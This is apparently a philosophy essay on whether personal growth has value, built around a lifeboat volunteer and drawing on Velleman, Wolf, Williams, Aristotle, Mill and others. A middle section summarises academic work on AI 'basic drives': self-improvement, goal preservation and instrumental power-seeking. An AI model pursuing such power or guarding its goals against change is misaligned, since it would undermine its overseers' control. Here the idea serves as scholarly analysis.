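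This debate is about well-being, so it bears on growth only indirectly. A person can become better off without improving, by inheriting money for example, and the volunteer may become a better sailor during the most miserable decade of her life. Comparing the two lives supports the value of growth only if the first life is better because of something in the person's own development.

### Why a rising life might be better

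Joshua Glasgow offers the simplest explanation. He thinks that when a person's life goes from good to bad, the loss is itself bad for her, in addition to the bad times that follow, and that a gain is itself good. He compares a year that begins with unemployment and loneliness and ends with love and a good job with a year that goes the other way. The love and the job come and go only by luck, so nobody has earned or wasted anything, yet the improving year still seems preferable to him. Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, shares Glasgow's preference but rejects his explanation.

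Velleman agrees that the trend can matter, but he thinks the connection between earlier and later events matters more and that timing alone matters little. A politician offered ten years of success might well not care whether they came in his thirties or his fifties, if nothing else differed. But suppose he has struggled for years, and then either wins an election or wins the lottery and retires. Even if both would make him equally well off from then on, only the election rewards his efforts, while the lottery makes them superfluous.

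Velleman makes the same point about marriage. Two people each have ten unhappy years of marriage followed by happiness. One divorces and marries someone else, while the other's first marriage gradually becomes a good one. He says the second person's bad years have been redeemed, but the first person's have only been offset.

Kauppinen and Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, go further than Velleman. Dorsey compares O. J. Simpson, who went from American football stardom to a murder trial and eventually prison, with an invented J. O. Nospmis, who goes from prison to a successful career as a basketball coach. He thinks Nospmis's life has something good that Simpson's lacks, even if neither man cares about the direction of his life. But for Dorsey the upward slope is only a sign that events in a life are connected in valuable ways.

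To specify the valuable connections, Kauppinen proposes that an event adds more to a person's life story if it does more to advance her goals, if those goals are worth more, and if she deserves her success because of how she used her abilities. He and Dorsey think later success makes the earlier struggle a better time than it would otherwise have been. Velleman thinks the bad years remain just as bad and only the life as a whole is better.

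To test whether improvement matters apart from the story behind it, Dorsey imagines two people who spend their whole lives attached to a machine that gives them pleasure. One gets a little more each year and the other a little less. Dorsey can't see why the timing of the pleasure should matter, and if he is right, a rise in well-being has no value by itself. Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well*, suggests a different test, because lives with nothing bad in them are so unusual that our judgements about them may be unreliable. He asks us to think of children with life-limiting conditions, who die very young. It seems better for such a child if her short life improves than if it gets worse, and we can't explain this by saying that her efforts paid off.

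Dunkle (2021), in *Growth and the Shape of a Life*, argues that a pauper who becomes a king seems to have a better life than a king who becomes a pauper because rising lives reveal growth. He denies that redemption has any value, and asks why it should be better for someone that a bad event led to a good one than that both simply happened. Choi (2022), in *The Nature of Diachronic Welfare*, defends the value of redemption with the example of an industrial accident that kills many workers but leads to safe workplaces. He thinks this accident is less bad than one that changes nothing. He may be right, but the dispute is about what is good for the person whose life it is, and the dead workers seem no better off.

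Dunkle's explanation would suit someone who thinks that improving is good in itself, but it doesn't cover every case. The person in Glasgow's lucky year need not have grown, and a dying child's life may improve only because her pain eases.

Other philosophers think the slope of a life makes no difference. Fred Feldman, a hedonist, suggests that, without realizing it, we credit the person in the rising life with some extra pleasure at seeing things improve. Or we may be admiring a kind of beauty in the life, which is different from its being good for the person who lives it. Hersch and Weltman (2024), in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, use Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who is born old and ages backwards. They imagine one Button who lives in the normal order, with well-being of 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 at successive stages, and another who goes through the same stages in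 reverse, so that both lives total 52.

At any moment, either Button would rather have good things ahead of him and bad things behind him, and so would prefer the rising life. But neither preference is for the upward slope itself. If the backwards Button's luck turned halfway through, his life would be shaped like a V, and he would still have the good future he wanted. This seems a good explanation of what people hope for in midlife. It is less convincing for a life that is over, when nothing lies ahead, although we may still be imagining such a life from the inside. In *A New Well-Being Atomism*, Hersch and Weltman defend the more general view that a life's value depends only on the value of its moments.

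### Putting numbers on improvement

For example, a life might have four equal stages, each with its own level of well-being. If gains and losses count in themselves, we could value that life by adding up the four levels, then adding 0.5 for each unit gained from one stage to the next and subtracting 0.5 for each unit lost.

| Levels | Total | Gains minus losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 20 | +6 | 23 |
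| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 20 | −6 | 17 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 2, 6, 4, 8 | 20 | +6 | 23 |

The steady life contains more well-being than the rising one, but now it loses to it by a point. The last life gets the same score as the first in spite of its setback, because the changes in the middle cancel out. The bonus is always half the difference between the last level and the first:

score = total + 0.5 × (last level − first level)

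This is a strange way to express the value of improving, since it ignores how much of her life a person spent getting better. If we counted only the gains, the life with the setback would score 24, because it contains 8 units of gain, and people would have a reason to lose their skills in order to regain them.

The formula also weights the first stage by 0.5 and the last by 1.5. Fletcher imagines a parent who reads the arguments for rising lives and moves from Nice Town to Underwhelming Town to give her child a slightly worse start. The child's adult life will be the same either way. If we lower the first stage of the steady life from 5.5 to 4.5, the child loses 1 unit of well-being and gains a bonus of 0.5, so the score drops from 22 to 21.5. The formula therefore implies that the parent shouldn't move, but also that moving does her child some good, which partly makes up for the harm. Fletcher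 thinks the parent has no reason to move at all.

Glasgow has some sympathy for the reply that such a reason exists but is always outweighed. He suggests that the value of a slope may always be less than the difference in well-being between the first moment and the last. In the example, the bonus would have to be below 1 for each unit. Fletcher calls the reply coherent but ad hoc, because it would be a striking coincidence if one kind of value always outweighed the other.

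The reply also depends on how long the low start lasts. Suppose each stage of the first life in the table is twenty years long, and we lower only the first two years, from 2 to 1. On the same scale, this reduces total well-being by a tenth of a unit. But the life now rises from 1 to 8, so the bonus grows by 0.5 and the score goes up from 23 to 23.4. A short, unhappy start therefore raises the bonus as much as a long one would, while barely reducing the total. Glasgow's principle prevents this if we take it literally and compare the slope with the difference between two single moments. But then the value of the slope is tiny compared with a lifetime of well-being, and it could do little more than break ties.

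Fletcher's own solution is to give the beginning of a life no special weight and count well-being at the end for more than well-being at other times. If we count the last stage one and a half times and the others normally, the rising life scores 24, the falling life 21 and the steady life 24.75. (Fletcher thinks of the end of a life as perhaps its last few hours, so these numbers only illustrate how the view works.) This view still ranks the rising life above the falling one, and it gives nobody a reason to make a childhood worse. But on this view improvement is not what makes the rising life better, since a life that was excellent throughout could end just as well.

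### Earned skill and given skill

In this example, a gain counts the same however it comes about. If a pill raised the volunteer from 2 to 8 after the first stage, her life would go 2, 8, 8, 8 and score 29, against 23 for the slow climb through practice. If she thinks her ten years of drills were worth something in themselves, she has to appeal to how she improved.

She should also check that the pill gives her everything the drills would. The drills may make her patient or teach her which crewmates keep calm in bad weather. If so, she has a reason to want those things, and we should compare the drills with a pill that supplies them too. Surveys about enhancement drugs can measure how people feel about such pills, but not whether a skill is worth more because someone worked for it.

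Gwen Bradford's account of achievement gives one reason to think that improving is good apart from the level reached. She holds that achievements have to be difficult, and that difficulty is part of what makes them valuable. Difficult things take effort, which exercises the will. If the volunteer learns to cross the harbour bar at night by getting it wrong forty times, she has achieved something. A crewmate who took the pill can cross the bar equally well, but his ability is not his achievement, although he may later achieve things with it.

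If difficulty adds value, however, people seem to have a reason to make things harder than necessary, for example by practising with one hand tied. Velleman notices a similar problem about means and ends. If a means had value in addition to the value of its end, we ought to pursue our ends by the most roundabout route.

A defender of difficulty could say that it adds value only when the task requires it. But the pill makes the drills unnecessary, so they would lose their special value once it went on sale. Alternatively, she could accept that unnecessary difficulty has some value, though usually less than whatever else people could do with the time. That is easier to believe, since people climb mountains that have a railway to the top and few of us think them foolish. But they want the climb itself, whereas the volunteer wants to be able to rescue a crew from a sinking trawler.

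Talent is another awkward case. A gifted recruit may learn in a month, with little effort, what takes the volunteer ten years. If difficulty depends on effort, the recruit's seamanship is less of an achievement, but it would be odd to feel sorry for her because she learned quickly. She can use the years she has saved to do something that is difficult even for her, and so can someone who takes the pill. The pill therefore reduces the worthwhile effort in a person's life only if they stop trying after taking it or have nothing difficult left to do.

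Kauppinen and Velleman would give the volunteer other reasons to prefer the drills. For Kauppinen, success adds more to a life when a person deserves it through her own agency, so a skill she earned should count for more than the same skill gained from a pill. Velleman's contrast between a reward and a windfall applies best to someone who has already worked hard. If the volunteer has practised for nine years and is close to mastering the boat, taking the pill would make those years unnecessary, much as the lottery did for the politician.

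A beginner has no hardship to redeem, so it is less clear that Velleman's view gives her a reason to refuse the pill. Choi distinguishes two ways of understanding redemption. On the first, redemption removes some of the badness of past hardship, so she loses nothing by taking the pill and avoiding the hardship. On the second, the connection between hardship and success is a further good, so she may have a reason to struggle first. But she would then be much like the parent who moves to Underwhelming Town, choosing a worse beginning for what it will add to the story.

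## Growth as preparation for action that matters

A volunteer who cared only about rescuing people would take the pill at once. She would see ten years of drills only as a way to become able to get a crew off a sinking trawler, and she would be glad to train for less time. An *instrumentalist* thinks this way about all growth. She holds that growth is worth having only for what it enables people to do, above all when the stakes are high.

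The instrumentalist's position explains why people care so much more about some kinds of growth than others. A surgeon who learns to stay calm when a patient starts to bleed and a man who learns to balance spoons on his nose may have worked equally hard. Almost everyone would think the surgeon's improvement more worth having, most obviously because it will save patients' lives. The position also explains what is wrong with the growth of Dewey's burglar, who has become more skilled but will use his skill to steal.

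### A purpose outside the skill

In *Something to Protect*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues that skill in reasoning must have a purpose other than itself. He thinks people acquire real skill more like characters in much Japanese fiction, whose power comes from having somebody to protect. A character who loses that person despairs and loses the power. In Western comics, he says, the hero gets his powers by accident and then looks for something to do with them.

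He asks which is better, saving 400 lives for certain or taking a 90 per cent chance of saving 500 and a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 450 people on average, but many people feel it is wrong to gamble with lives and that a rational person would choose the certainty. Now suppose your daughter is one of the 500, and you don't know whether she would be among the 400 saved for certain. She has an 80 per cent chance of living if you choose the certainty and a 90 per cent chance if you gamble. A parent who cares more about her daughter than about being rational will gamble, and may conclude that she had the wrong idea of what was rational. A parent who cared mainly about living up to her idea of rationality would have had no reason to question it.

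The same thing could happen on the lifeboat. Suppose the volunteer always approaches a wreck from the same side because her first coxswain taught her to, and the crew grade each other in drills on how neatly they do it. She will never learn from the drills that this approach is wrong for some wrecks. If she cares more about the people in the water than about her style, one bad night may be enough to make her change it, but if she wants to be a fine seaman by her own standards, she may blame the weather and keep doing it the same way.

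This is a good argument that a skill needs some test the person practising it doesn't control, but a weaker argument that it needs high stakes. A chess player who overrates her attack will find out by losing games, even if little depends on them. An important purpose may also provide very little feedback. When a reader supposed that Yudkowsky's cause gave him daily feedback, Yudkowsky answered that he didn't expect to learn of his final success or failure for probably at least ten years. He said he meant that a strong enough purpose overcomes habit and the fear of what other people think. That may well be true, but much of his evidence is his own experience. By his account, believing that he ought to be rational had made him better than average, and he improved further only when he had something terribly important to do.

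Another reader of the essay wrote that he had nothing desperately important to protect but very much wanted to believe true things, and asked whether he was doomed. Yudkowsky said he couldn't answer from experience, since he had never had to look for his own purpose, and asked whether believing true things was what the reader wanted most. If it was, a love of truth for its own sake might do everything the daughter does in the example.

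The essay is about how people acquire a skill, not what makes the skill worth having. A man might learn to sail well only because lives depended on it, and his sailing might still be good in itself. Yudkowsky is not a pure instrumentalist either. He thinks a person should strictly subordinate the beauty of good reasoning to a higher cause, but he ends by saying that nobody will master reasoning without appreciating that beauty "for its own sake".

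### Almost any goal is a reason to improve

Instrumentalists can argue for growth without relying on emergencies. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking AI systems will tend to improve themselves, whatever their goals are. Such a system chooses the actions that are most likely to achieve its goal, and becoming more capable will help it in everything it does later. As Omohundro put it in a talk on the paper, it will have "better performance forever". On the website Self-Aware Systems, he gives the example of a robot that only plays chess. It would have a reason to study computer science, because more efficient algorithms lead to better chess.

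This reasoning applies to people as well as machines. A person who wants to save lives, make money or win at chess has a reason to become more capable, and so does a person who doesn't yet know what she will want. An instrumentalist can therefore explain why so many people approve of growth. If almost any goal provides a reason to improve, people with very different goals will all have reason to praise improvement, even if it has no value in itself.

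One exception, mentioned in the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, is a system whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. A more interesting exception is growth that changes what a person cares about. In a 2007 talk, Omohundro compared a change of goals to trying crack for the first time. The future addict might feel blissful, but the person deciding now can see that life as terrible and refuse. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) thinks this sort of worry would lead many AI systems to avoid improving themselves. He imagines a system that makes paper clips and builds a more capable successor with a copy of its own goal. If each gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the successor becomes a stronger competitor for the same steel.

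People face a milder version of the problem. Suppose a salvage company offers the volunteer a job that would make her a far better sailor, but she has noticed that its captains come to care more about cargo than about crews. If she wants to rescue people, she has an instrumental reason to turn the job down, even though she would remain a worse sailor.

It also doesn't follow that people will, or should, pursue whatever would help them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Likewise, a volunteer whose father is ill may skip the drill without doubting that it is useful.

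People also can't always decide what to learn by asking what is generally useful. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision trees and agents with randomly chosen goals to defend a modest version of Omohundro's idea. He finds some truth in the claim that power, which includes cognitive enhancement, is useful for most goals. But he also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give unless we know something about its goals. Somebody choosing between courses in navigation and nursing might find that neither would prepare her better for life in general, so she would first have to decide what she wanted to do.

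### How many hours to train

Even a useful skill takes time to learn, and a simple model shows how much training would be worth it for an instrumentalist. Suppose that after *h* hours of training the volunteer's competence is 1 − e^(−h/100), where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. Early hours help a lot and later ones less and less. Each hour costs her 1 unit of whatever else she could have done with it. With probability *p*, somebody will need rescuing. Full competence would then avert a loss of 1,000 units, and partial competence a proportionate share of it. The expected benefit of training, minus its cost, is:

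net benefit = 1,000p × (1 − e^(−h/100)) − h

After *h* hours, each further hour of training is worth about 10p × e^(−h/100). She should continue until this falls to 1, the cost of an hour, so the best amount of training is 100 × ln(10p) hours, or zero if *p* is 0.1 or less. The last column of the table adds the cost of the training to the expected loss that remains after it.

| Chance of a rescue | Best hours | Competence | Net benefit | Remaining loss plus cost |
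|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 69 | 0.5 | 31 | 169 |
| 0.5 | 161 | 0.8 | 239 | 261 |
| 1 | 230 | 0.9 | 670 | 330 |

When the chance of a rescue is 0.2, she should stop after about 69 hours, even though she is then only half as good as she could become. A perfectionist who valued her full development would say that she had missed something, while an instrumentalist would say that stopping was sensible. An advantage of the instrumentalist view is that it gives a more practical answer than "as much as possible" to the question of how much self-improvement is enough.

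If the chance falls from 0.2 to 0.1, half the danger remains but all of the reason to train has gone. Even the first hour would now bring slightly less than 1 unit of benefit. So on this view the value of growth depends on danger, or at least on there being something important that skill can affect. The sea could become safe through no fault of the volunteer's, and she would then have nothing to train for. (Yudkowsky's later essay *Higher Purpose* takes up what people might live for once nobody needs rescuing.)

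This dependence will depress some readers, but it gives the instrumentalist no reason to hope for storms. The last column rises with the danger. People on the most dangerous coast have the most skilled volunteers and are still the worst off, even after counting everything their skill saves. The instrumentalist can admire what hardship does for people's abilities and still be pleased when it ends, as a firefighter can be pleased that there are fewer fires.

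The figures also depend on treating training as preparation for one possible event. If the skill never fades and there is a 2 per cent chance of a rescue in each of the next ten years, the expected number of rescues is still 0.2 and the best amount of training is still 69 hours. A skill that is useful against two separate dangers, each with a chance of 0.1, also justifies 69 hours, though neither danger alone would justify even one. This gives some support to Kant's advice to acquire abilities that serve many possible ends, and to acquiring them early in life. If the volunteer enjoys the drills, so that the burden of each hour is only half a unit, she should do 69 hours even when the chance of a rescue is 0.1.

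The least realistic assumption is probably that half the competence averts half the loss. A half-trained crew may save nobody and get into trouble themselves. If competence below 0.8 is useless and 0.8 averts the whole loss, then at a chance of 0.2 the volunteer should train for 161 hours, for a net benefit of 39. She should either do all 161 hours or not start, which few people who have watched beginners in a boat would find absurd.

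### Acting in order to be good

Instrumentalists can also complain about their opponents' motives. Somebody who goes out in the lifeboat to become a better person seems to be thinking of themselves rather than the people who need rescuing. Bernard Williams examines this complaint in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, an essay in his 1981 collection *Moral Luck*. He considers a man who must either kill one person or let somebody else kill that person and several others. If the man refuses to kill, a utilitarian, who judges actions by how much they add to everyone's welfare, may accuse him of letting others die to keep his own hands clean.

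Williams thinks such an accusation is fair only if the man acted out of concern for himself as a good person. Doing something with worse results isn't enough. Williams distinguishes acting out of great love for Isolde from acting out of concern for one's image as a great Tristan. The self-indulgent man thinks about expressing his own generosity instead of what other people need, and he takes pleasure in having expressed it. Williams thinks this misdirects the man's concern as well as his attention, and affects what he does.

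The difference might show on the lifeboat when a crewmate steers better than the volunteer in a following sea. The volunteer will hand over the wheel if she wants the man in the water to live, but she may keep it if she wants to be the person who rescues him.

But Williams was defending people who refuse to do terrible things for the sake of better results, and he denied that they must be self-indulgent. He also pointed out that a utilitarian can have the same fault, since he may care less about other people than about "himself caring about other people". An instrumentalist who trains for disasters because she likes to picture herself as the rescuer has this fault, even though she is right about the purpose of training. The charge of self-indulgence is therefore about a motive that people on either side can have.

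Someone who thinks growth is good in itself can reply that it may be good even if a person should not aim at it during a rescue. Williams supports this reply by distinguishing between having a thought about one's own disposition and being motivated by that thought. He adds that in the case of courage, the thought may even strengthen the original motive. It is also sometimes proper to think about oneself. A person deciding whether to take a navigation course can hardly avoid it, and she can make that decision when no one needs rescuing.

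But Williams doubted that we can keep values and thoughts apart. He held that thinking a certain way about what to do makes someone a certain kind of person, so some kinds of reflection are incompatible with some kinds of character. He was criticizing utilitarians who want people to be affectionate and generous but also want all their actions to produce the best results. Affectionate people will sometimes do what affection requires when utilitarianism requires something else, and they couldn't be affectionate without these lapses.

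This is less of a problem for someone who values growth. She can want the volunteer to be completely absorbed in a rescue, because valuing growth doesn't require her to act differently from a person who is absorbed in it. Growth and the rescue would conflict only in unusual cases, for instance if a trainee could learn a great deal by steering during a real emergency. The trainee's growth should then give way, because somebody's life matters more. Williams's worry remains only as a psychological one, since people who have spent years thinking about their own development may find it hard to stop when the boat launches.

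### Wolf's objection

Susan Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, describes a person with the opposite problem, the moral saint, whose every action is as morally good as possible. If he spends all his time feeding the hungry, healing the sick or raising money for Oxfam, he isn't reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving his backhand. He might happen to have a useful talent, such as a good golf game that brings in a large donation. But Wolf says that such talents can only be "happy accidents" for him, because he can't encourage them for their own sakes. She is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are moral saints.

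The training model gives the same result. If nothing important depends on the oboe, the best number of hours to practise it is zero. Even seamanship is worth less training if the hours are taken from caring for the sick. Suppose this raises the value lost per hour of training from 1 unit to 2. At a chance of 0.2, the best amount of training then falls from 69 hours to none.

An instrumentalist about growth doesn't have to be a saint. She may think that morality leaves her free to spend most of her evenings as she likes. But Wolf has a further objection, about how people value their talents, that applies to this instrumentalist too. One person loves literature for its insights into human nature, and another loves growing roses because roses are beautiful and delicate. Saying that they value these things as means to some further goal misdescribes them. Wolf makes a similar criticism of the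 Kantian, who would develop his powers out of reverence for the dignity of rational beings. She calls this a noble motive, but hardly the one we would expect behind somebody's ambition to dance as well as Fred Astaire.

Robert Adams (1984) replied that real saints are nothing like the ones Wolf describes. He thought St Francis was more likely to be taken for an eccentric than for a man with no character of his own, and pointed out that saints have often offended people by telling the truth when they might have been nice. He also thought that saints typically have an exceptional capacity for joy. Adams may be right about saints, but this doesn't help the instrumentalist much. If St Francis took joy in things for themselves, he is another person whose way of valuing things the instrumentalist has failed to describe.

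### What an instrumentalist can say

She might begin with rest. People who do nothing but good works wear out, so a few hours a week with the oboe could make someone more useful overall. Wolf finds this inadequate. The hours would have to be few, and the player would have to keep checking that they were still making her more useful and be ready to stop if they weren't. Wolf thinks that only "weak and somewhat peculiar sorts of passions" could survive these conditions. People who love music passionately will also leave a concert if their child is ill, but they leave because something more important has come up, and they would be sorry to go. Someone who plays in order to rest would have no reason to regret stopping once playing no longer rested her.

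She could say instead that enjoying the oboe is a part of human happiness and not a means to it. Wolf accepts this but answers that the player would still value the oboe only as a contribution to happiness, and so should be willing to exchange it for anything that contributed as much. A man who loves his roses would not exchange them for an equally enjoyable stamp collection. Wolf thinks such activities make people happy because they are valuable in more direct ways. That seems right about the man's reasons, since he would probably enjoy the roses less if he thought them worthless. It shows that he must believe in their value to enjoy them so much, but not that his belief is true.

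Wolf doesn't discuss one reply, which distinguishes gaining a capacity from exercising it. The oboist plays scales so that she can play Mozart, which is what she loves. Her growth is therefore a means, though not to safety or anyone's welfare. This is probably true of a lot of practice. But the reply changes the instrumentalist's position, which began as the claim that growth matters when something important depends on it. If playing an instrument well counts as important whether or not anyone benefits, the instrumentalist has accepted much of what perfectionists say about exercising human capacities, and disagrees with them only about whether gaining those capacities is valuable in itself.

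The instrumentalist's best reply is to separate the reason a talent is worth having from what the talented person should have in mind, as her opponents did when they were charged with self-indulgence. Perhaps people become really good at things only if they love them, as Yudkowsky suggests about reasoning. If so, she should want the volunteer to love boats and forget about their usefulness. Wolf's account of how people value their talents would then be accurate, and she would have no reason to deny it.

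The instrumentalist view runs into difficulty when a talent stops being useful. If the sea becomes safe, the volunteer who loves boats will keep taking hers out through the surf, leaving less time for everything else she could be doing. The instrumentalist has to call this a mistake, even though it comes from an attitude the instrumentalist was right to encourage. This position is consistent but uncomfortable. Williams saw a similar tension in utilitarians who praise warm and spontaneous people, since they end up wanting the world to contain people who will sometimes give the wrong answer about what to do.

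Wolf would say that the volunteer need not be making any mistake. She thinks we can judge what kinds of people it would be good to be from a "point of view of individual perfection", which is neither moral nor selfish. From that point of view, a fine seaman on a safe coast may still have something worth having. Wolf also argues that saints lack some good qualities, which we ought to like, so we don't dislike saints only because they make us aware of our own faults. An instrumentalist denies that those qualities are good in themselves, so the essay is better evidence of how people value their talents than of whether they are right to. The instrumentalist can add, following Omohundro, that creatures with almost any goals would have reason to value improvement. But that explains a general fondness for getting better at things more easily than a love of something particular, such as roses.

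## Growth as a part of acting well

Several philosophers have thought that growth in character has constitutive value, as a part of acting well. Musical skill is similar. An oboist who practises scales in order to play Mozart seems to value her growth as a means, but the skill she gains is part of her playing, which lasts only as long as she uses it. By contrast, a rescued crew is still alive after the volunteer who rescued them has gone home.

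### Aristotle on having a virtue and using it

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle said it makes a considerable difference whether the best thing in human life is having virtue or using it. Someone can have a virtue without doing any good with it, for example while asleep, but anyone using a virtue is acting well. He compared this to the Olympic Games, where only competitors can win the crown, even if stronger and better-looking people are present. By this standard, the volunteer's courage would add nothing to her life if she never acted on it.

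An instrumentalist could agree with all of that. Aristotle disagrees with her when he distinguishes making something from doing something. A builder aims at a house, which exists apart from the building of it, but good action is its own end. If the volunteer tells a nervous trainee the truth about the forecast, her honesty is part of the truthful conversation, not a means of producing it. A rescue involves both making and doing, since the crew's survival is a product, like the house, while going out bravely to fetch them is an end in itself.

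Aristotle also thought that people acquire virtues by practising them, as they learn to build by building. A recruit who takes the boat through surf for the fourth time is acting fairly bravely and also becoming braver, so courage may not require a separate period of preparation. But Aristotle held that a learner's brave act falls short of that of a brave person, who chooses it for its own sake and from a settled character. Much other training is only preparation, as when a runner trains through the winter but can win the crown only by competing. The Olympic comparison therefore supports the value of using a capacity, but it supports the value of gaining one only to the extent that the person is already acting well while she gains it.

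This may sound harsh to a volunteer who spends ten years on call without being sent to an emergency. Aristotle could reply that she has still exercised some virtues in that time. She has left parties early, checked the engine in the rain and turned up when she would rather have stayed at home, all of which takes patience and reliability, if not much courage.

### Mill on how a means becomes a part

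Many people begin to practise a virtue for the sake of something else. In *Of What Sort of Proof the Principle of Utility Is Susceptible*, the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill tried to explain how they come to care about it for itself. He needed an explanation because he was a hedonist but admitted that some people want virtue for its own sake. He argued that people first want virtue because it brings pleasure or protects them from pain, and in time associate it so closely with these results that they want it "not as a means to happiness, but as a part of their happiness".

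This could easily be true of the volunteer. Perhaps she first learned to be patient with trainees because impatient instructors lose recruits. Twenty years later she would be ashamed to lose her temper with a trainee, even if she knew he was leaving the next day.

In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore accused Mill of contradicting himself by saying that people desire only pleasure and also that some people desire virtue or money for its own sake. Calling these things parts of happiness doesn't help if happiness is just pleasure, because coins are not part of anyone's pleasant feelings. Mill could reply that the pleasant awareness of being virtuous is the part of happiness. But someone who wrongly thought herself virtuous would have the same awareness, so virtue itself would not be part of happiness. Moore seems to be right that Mill can't keep both claims. A reader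 who isn't a hedonist can still accept Mill's account of how people's desires change.

Mill's example of money raises a different difficulty. He observed that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, but people come to want it for itself by the same process of association. We usually think a miser has made a mistake, so Mill needs to explain why the lover of virtue hasn't made the same one. His answer was that loving money often makes people harmful to others, whereas loving virtue makes them a blessing. That is a good reason for parents and schools to encourage a love of virtue, but an instrumental one. Mill shows how growth can become part of a person's happiness, but not that she is right to care about it once it stops being useful.

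### Confucius on learning for oneself

According to *The Analects of Confucius* (1995), a translation of the sayings that followers attributed to the Chinese teacher, people in ancient times studied for themselves, while people in his own day studied for others. Commentators usually take "for others" to mean "in order to impress others", and the book opens by praising a person who doesn't mind when nobody recognises him. On this reading, Confucius was criticising people who study to be admired, rather than praising learning as an end in itself. He would not have objected to a volunteer who studied the tides in order to save lives.

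Later in the same book, Confucius's pupil Zilu asks what makes someone a gentleman. Confucius says that a gentleman cultivates himself with reverence. When Zilu asks whether that is all, Confucius adds that a gentleman cultivates himself to bring peace to others. Zilu asks again, and Confucius says that a gentleman cultivates himself to bring peace to all the people, which even the sage kings Yao and Shun found hard.

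When Zilu presses him, Confucius repeats his first answer and widens the group of people who benefit. He never withdraws that answer, though an instrumentalist might say that he gave the real reason only when pressed. The Chinese word that translators render as "to" can mean "and thereby" as well as "in order to". If it means "and thereby", becoming a better person is largely a matter of treating parents, guests and subjects properly, which brings them peace. This fits the worries Confucius lists in another translation, *論語 Lun Yu, the Analects of Confucius*, which include both failing to cultivate virtue and failing to practise what he had learned about duty.

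Confucius also believed that a good ruler's character would spread through a whole country. His own career gives little support to this empirical claim, since he spent years travelling from state to state without finding a ruler who would take his advice for long. The smaller claim, about how a person treats those around him, doesn't depend on the claim about rulers.

### Callard on learning what to value

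A person can treat growth as a means only if they know roughly what it is a means to. In her book *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that learners often don't know this. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class to appreciate music more. The student can't yet say properly what is good about music, because she hopes to learn that from the class.

Callard's central thesis, according to the review *Aspiration* in The Philosophers' Magazine, is that aspiration is a distinct activity with its own kind of reason, which she calls proleptic, meaning "anticipating". In another review of her book, also titled *Aspiration*, Thomason explains that a person acting on a proleptic reason can be rational even though she knows her idea of the good she is after is not quite right.

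Callard thinks people come to value parenthood, for example, through a long process, whereas some other philosophers treat a change of values as a single large decision, after which the change happens by itself. People who are considering having children imagine what it would be like and spend time with other people's children, with plenty of false starts. The moment when a couple says "let's go for it" is one episode in this process, and much of the work comes before and after it.

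If Callard is right, some growth is not a means to any end the learner already has. But she distinguishes aspiration from ambition, which is the pursuit of something whose value a person already grasps. Much of the volunteer's growth is ambition, because she knew why drowning was bad before she first stepped into a boat. A better example of aspiration would be a recruit who joined for the companionship and gradually comes to suspect that the more experienced crew members care about something he doesn't yet see.

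Even the recruit's case doesn't show that growth has value apart from what it leads to. His coxswain can see what he is growing towards, and may regard the drills as a way of getting him there. Callard's argument is about what the recruit himself can have in mind. He may be unable to think of his growth as a means to an end, even though it is one.

The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that Callard's learners have no desire to do what they are learning to do, only an intellectual respect for it. Most people who study music already like some of it. They follow that liking and find more to like, which is less mysterious than pursuing a value they can't grasp. This seems to describe most learning better than Callard's account does. But enjoying a catchy tune gives a person very little idea of what is good in a late Beethoven quartet, so part of Callard's puzzle remains.

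### Does acting well need danger?

If growing in courage is part of acting well, a safer world gives people fewer chances to act well in that way. Aristotle didn't think anyone should regret this. In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he remarked that nobody chooses war for the sake of fighting. People fight so that they can live in peace, and a man who turned his friends into enemies to have battles would seem utterly murderous. Aristotle added that the gods have no dangers to face or debts to repay, and nobody thinks them worse off for it. He concluded that courage and statesmanship, though noble, come second to contemplation, which doesn't depend on something having gone wrong.

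The philosopher of religion John Hick was more inclined to think that people need hardship. In *God, Soul-Making and Non-Moral Evil*, he states the problem of evil as a dilemma. A perfectly loving God would want to abolish evil and an all-powerful God could, yet evil exists. Hick responded that God made the world as a place where people can develop good characters, a process he called "soul-making".

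To support this, in the extract *John Hick on soul-making*, Hick asks us to imagine a paradise where nobody can come to harm. Gravity would have to switch off whenever somebody fell from a cliff. There could be no science, because there would be no stable world to study, and people would drift about as if in a dream. If doing wrong means harming someone, nobody could do wrong, so nobody could do right either, and courage would have no point. Such a world might be full of pleasure, but Hick thinks it would be a very bad place to become a good person.

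Hick is surely right that courage needs danger, or at least the belief in it. A volunteer's concern for the crew of a sinking trawler is genuine even if the report is a hoax and there is no crew. He is less convincing about character in general. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, describes virtue as a fitting attitude to other goods and evils, so being glad of somebody's pleasure is as much a virtue as being sorry for their pain. In a world without suffering, people could still be pleased, or envious, when a friend solved a difficult problem. They would lose only the virtues that respond to evil. Hick's paradise is also far stranger than a safe coast, because better forecasts and sounder hulls would prevent most shipwrecks without interfering with gravity.

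J. L. Mackie attacked this kind of argument in *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955), before Hick published his version. Mackie calls pain and disease first-order evils, and pleasure and health first-order goods. Sympathy and heroism are second-order goods, because they can exist only as responses to first-order evils. People who defend God in this way say that the second-order goods are important enough to justify the pain and disease that make them possible.

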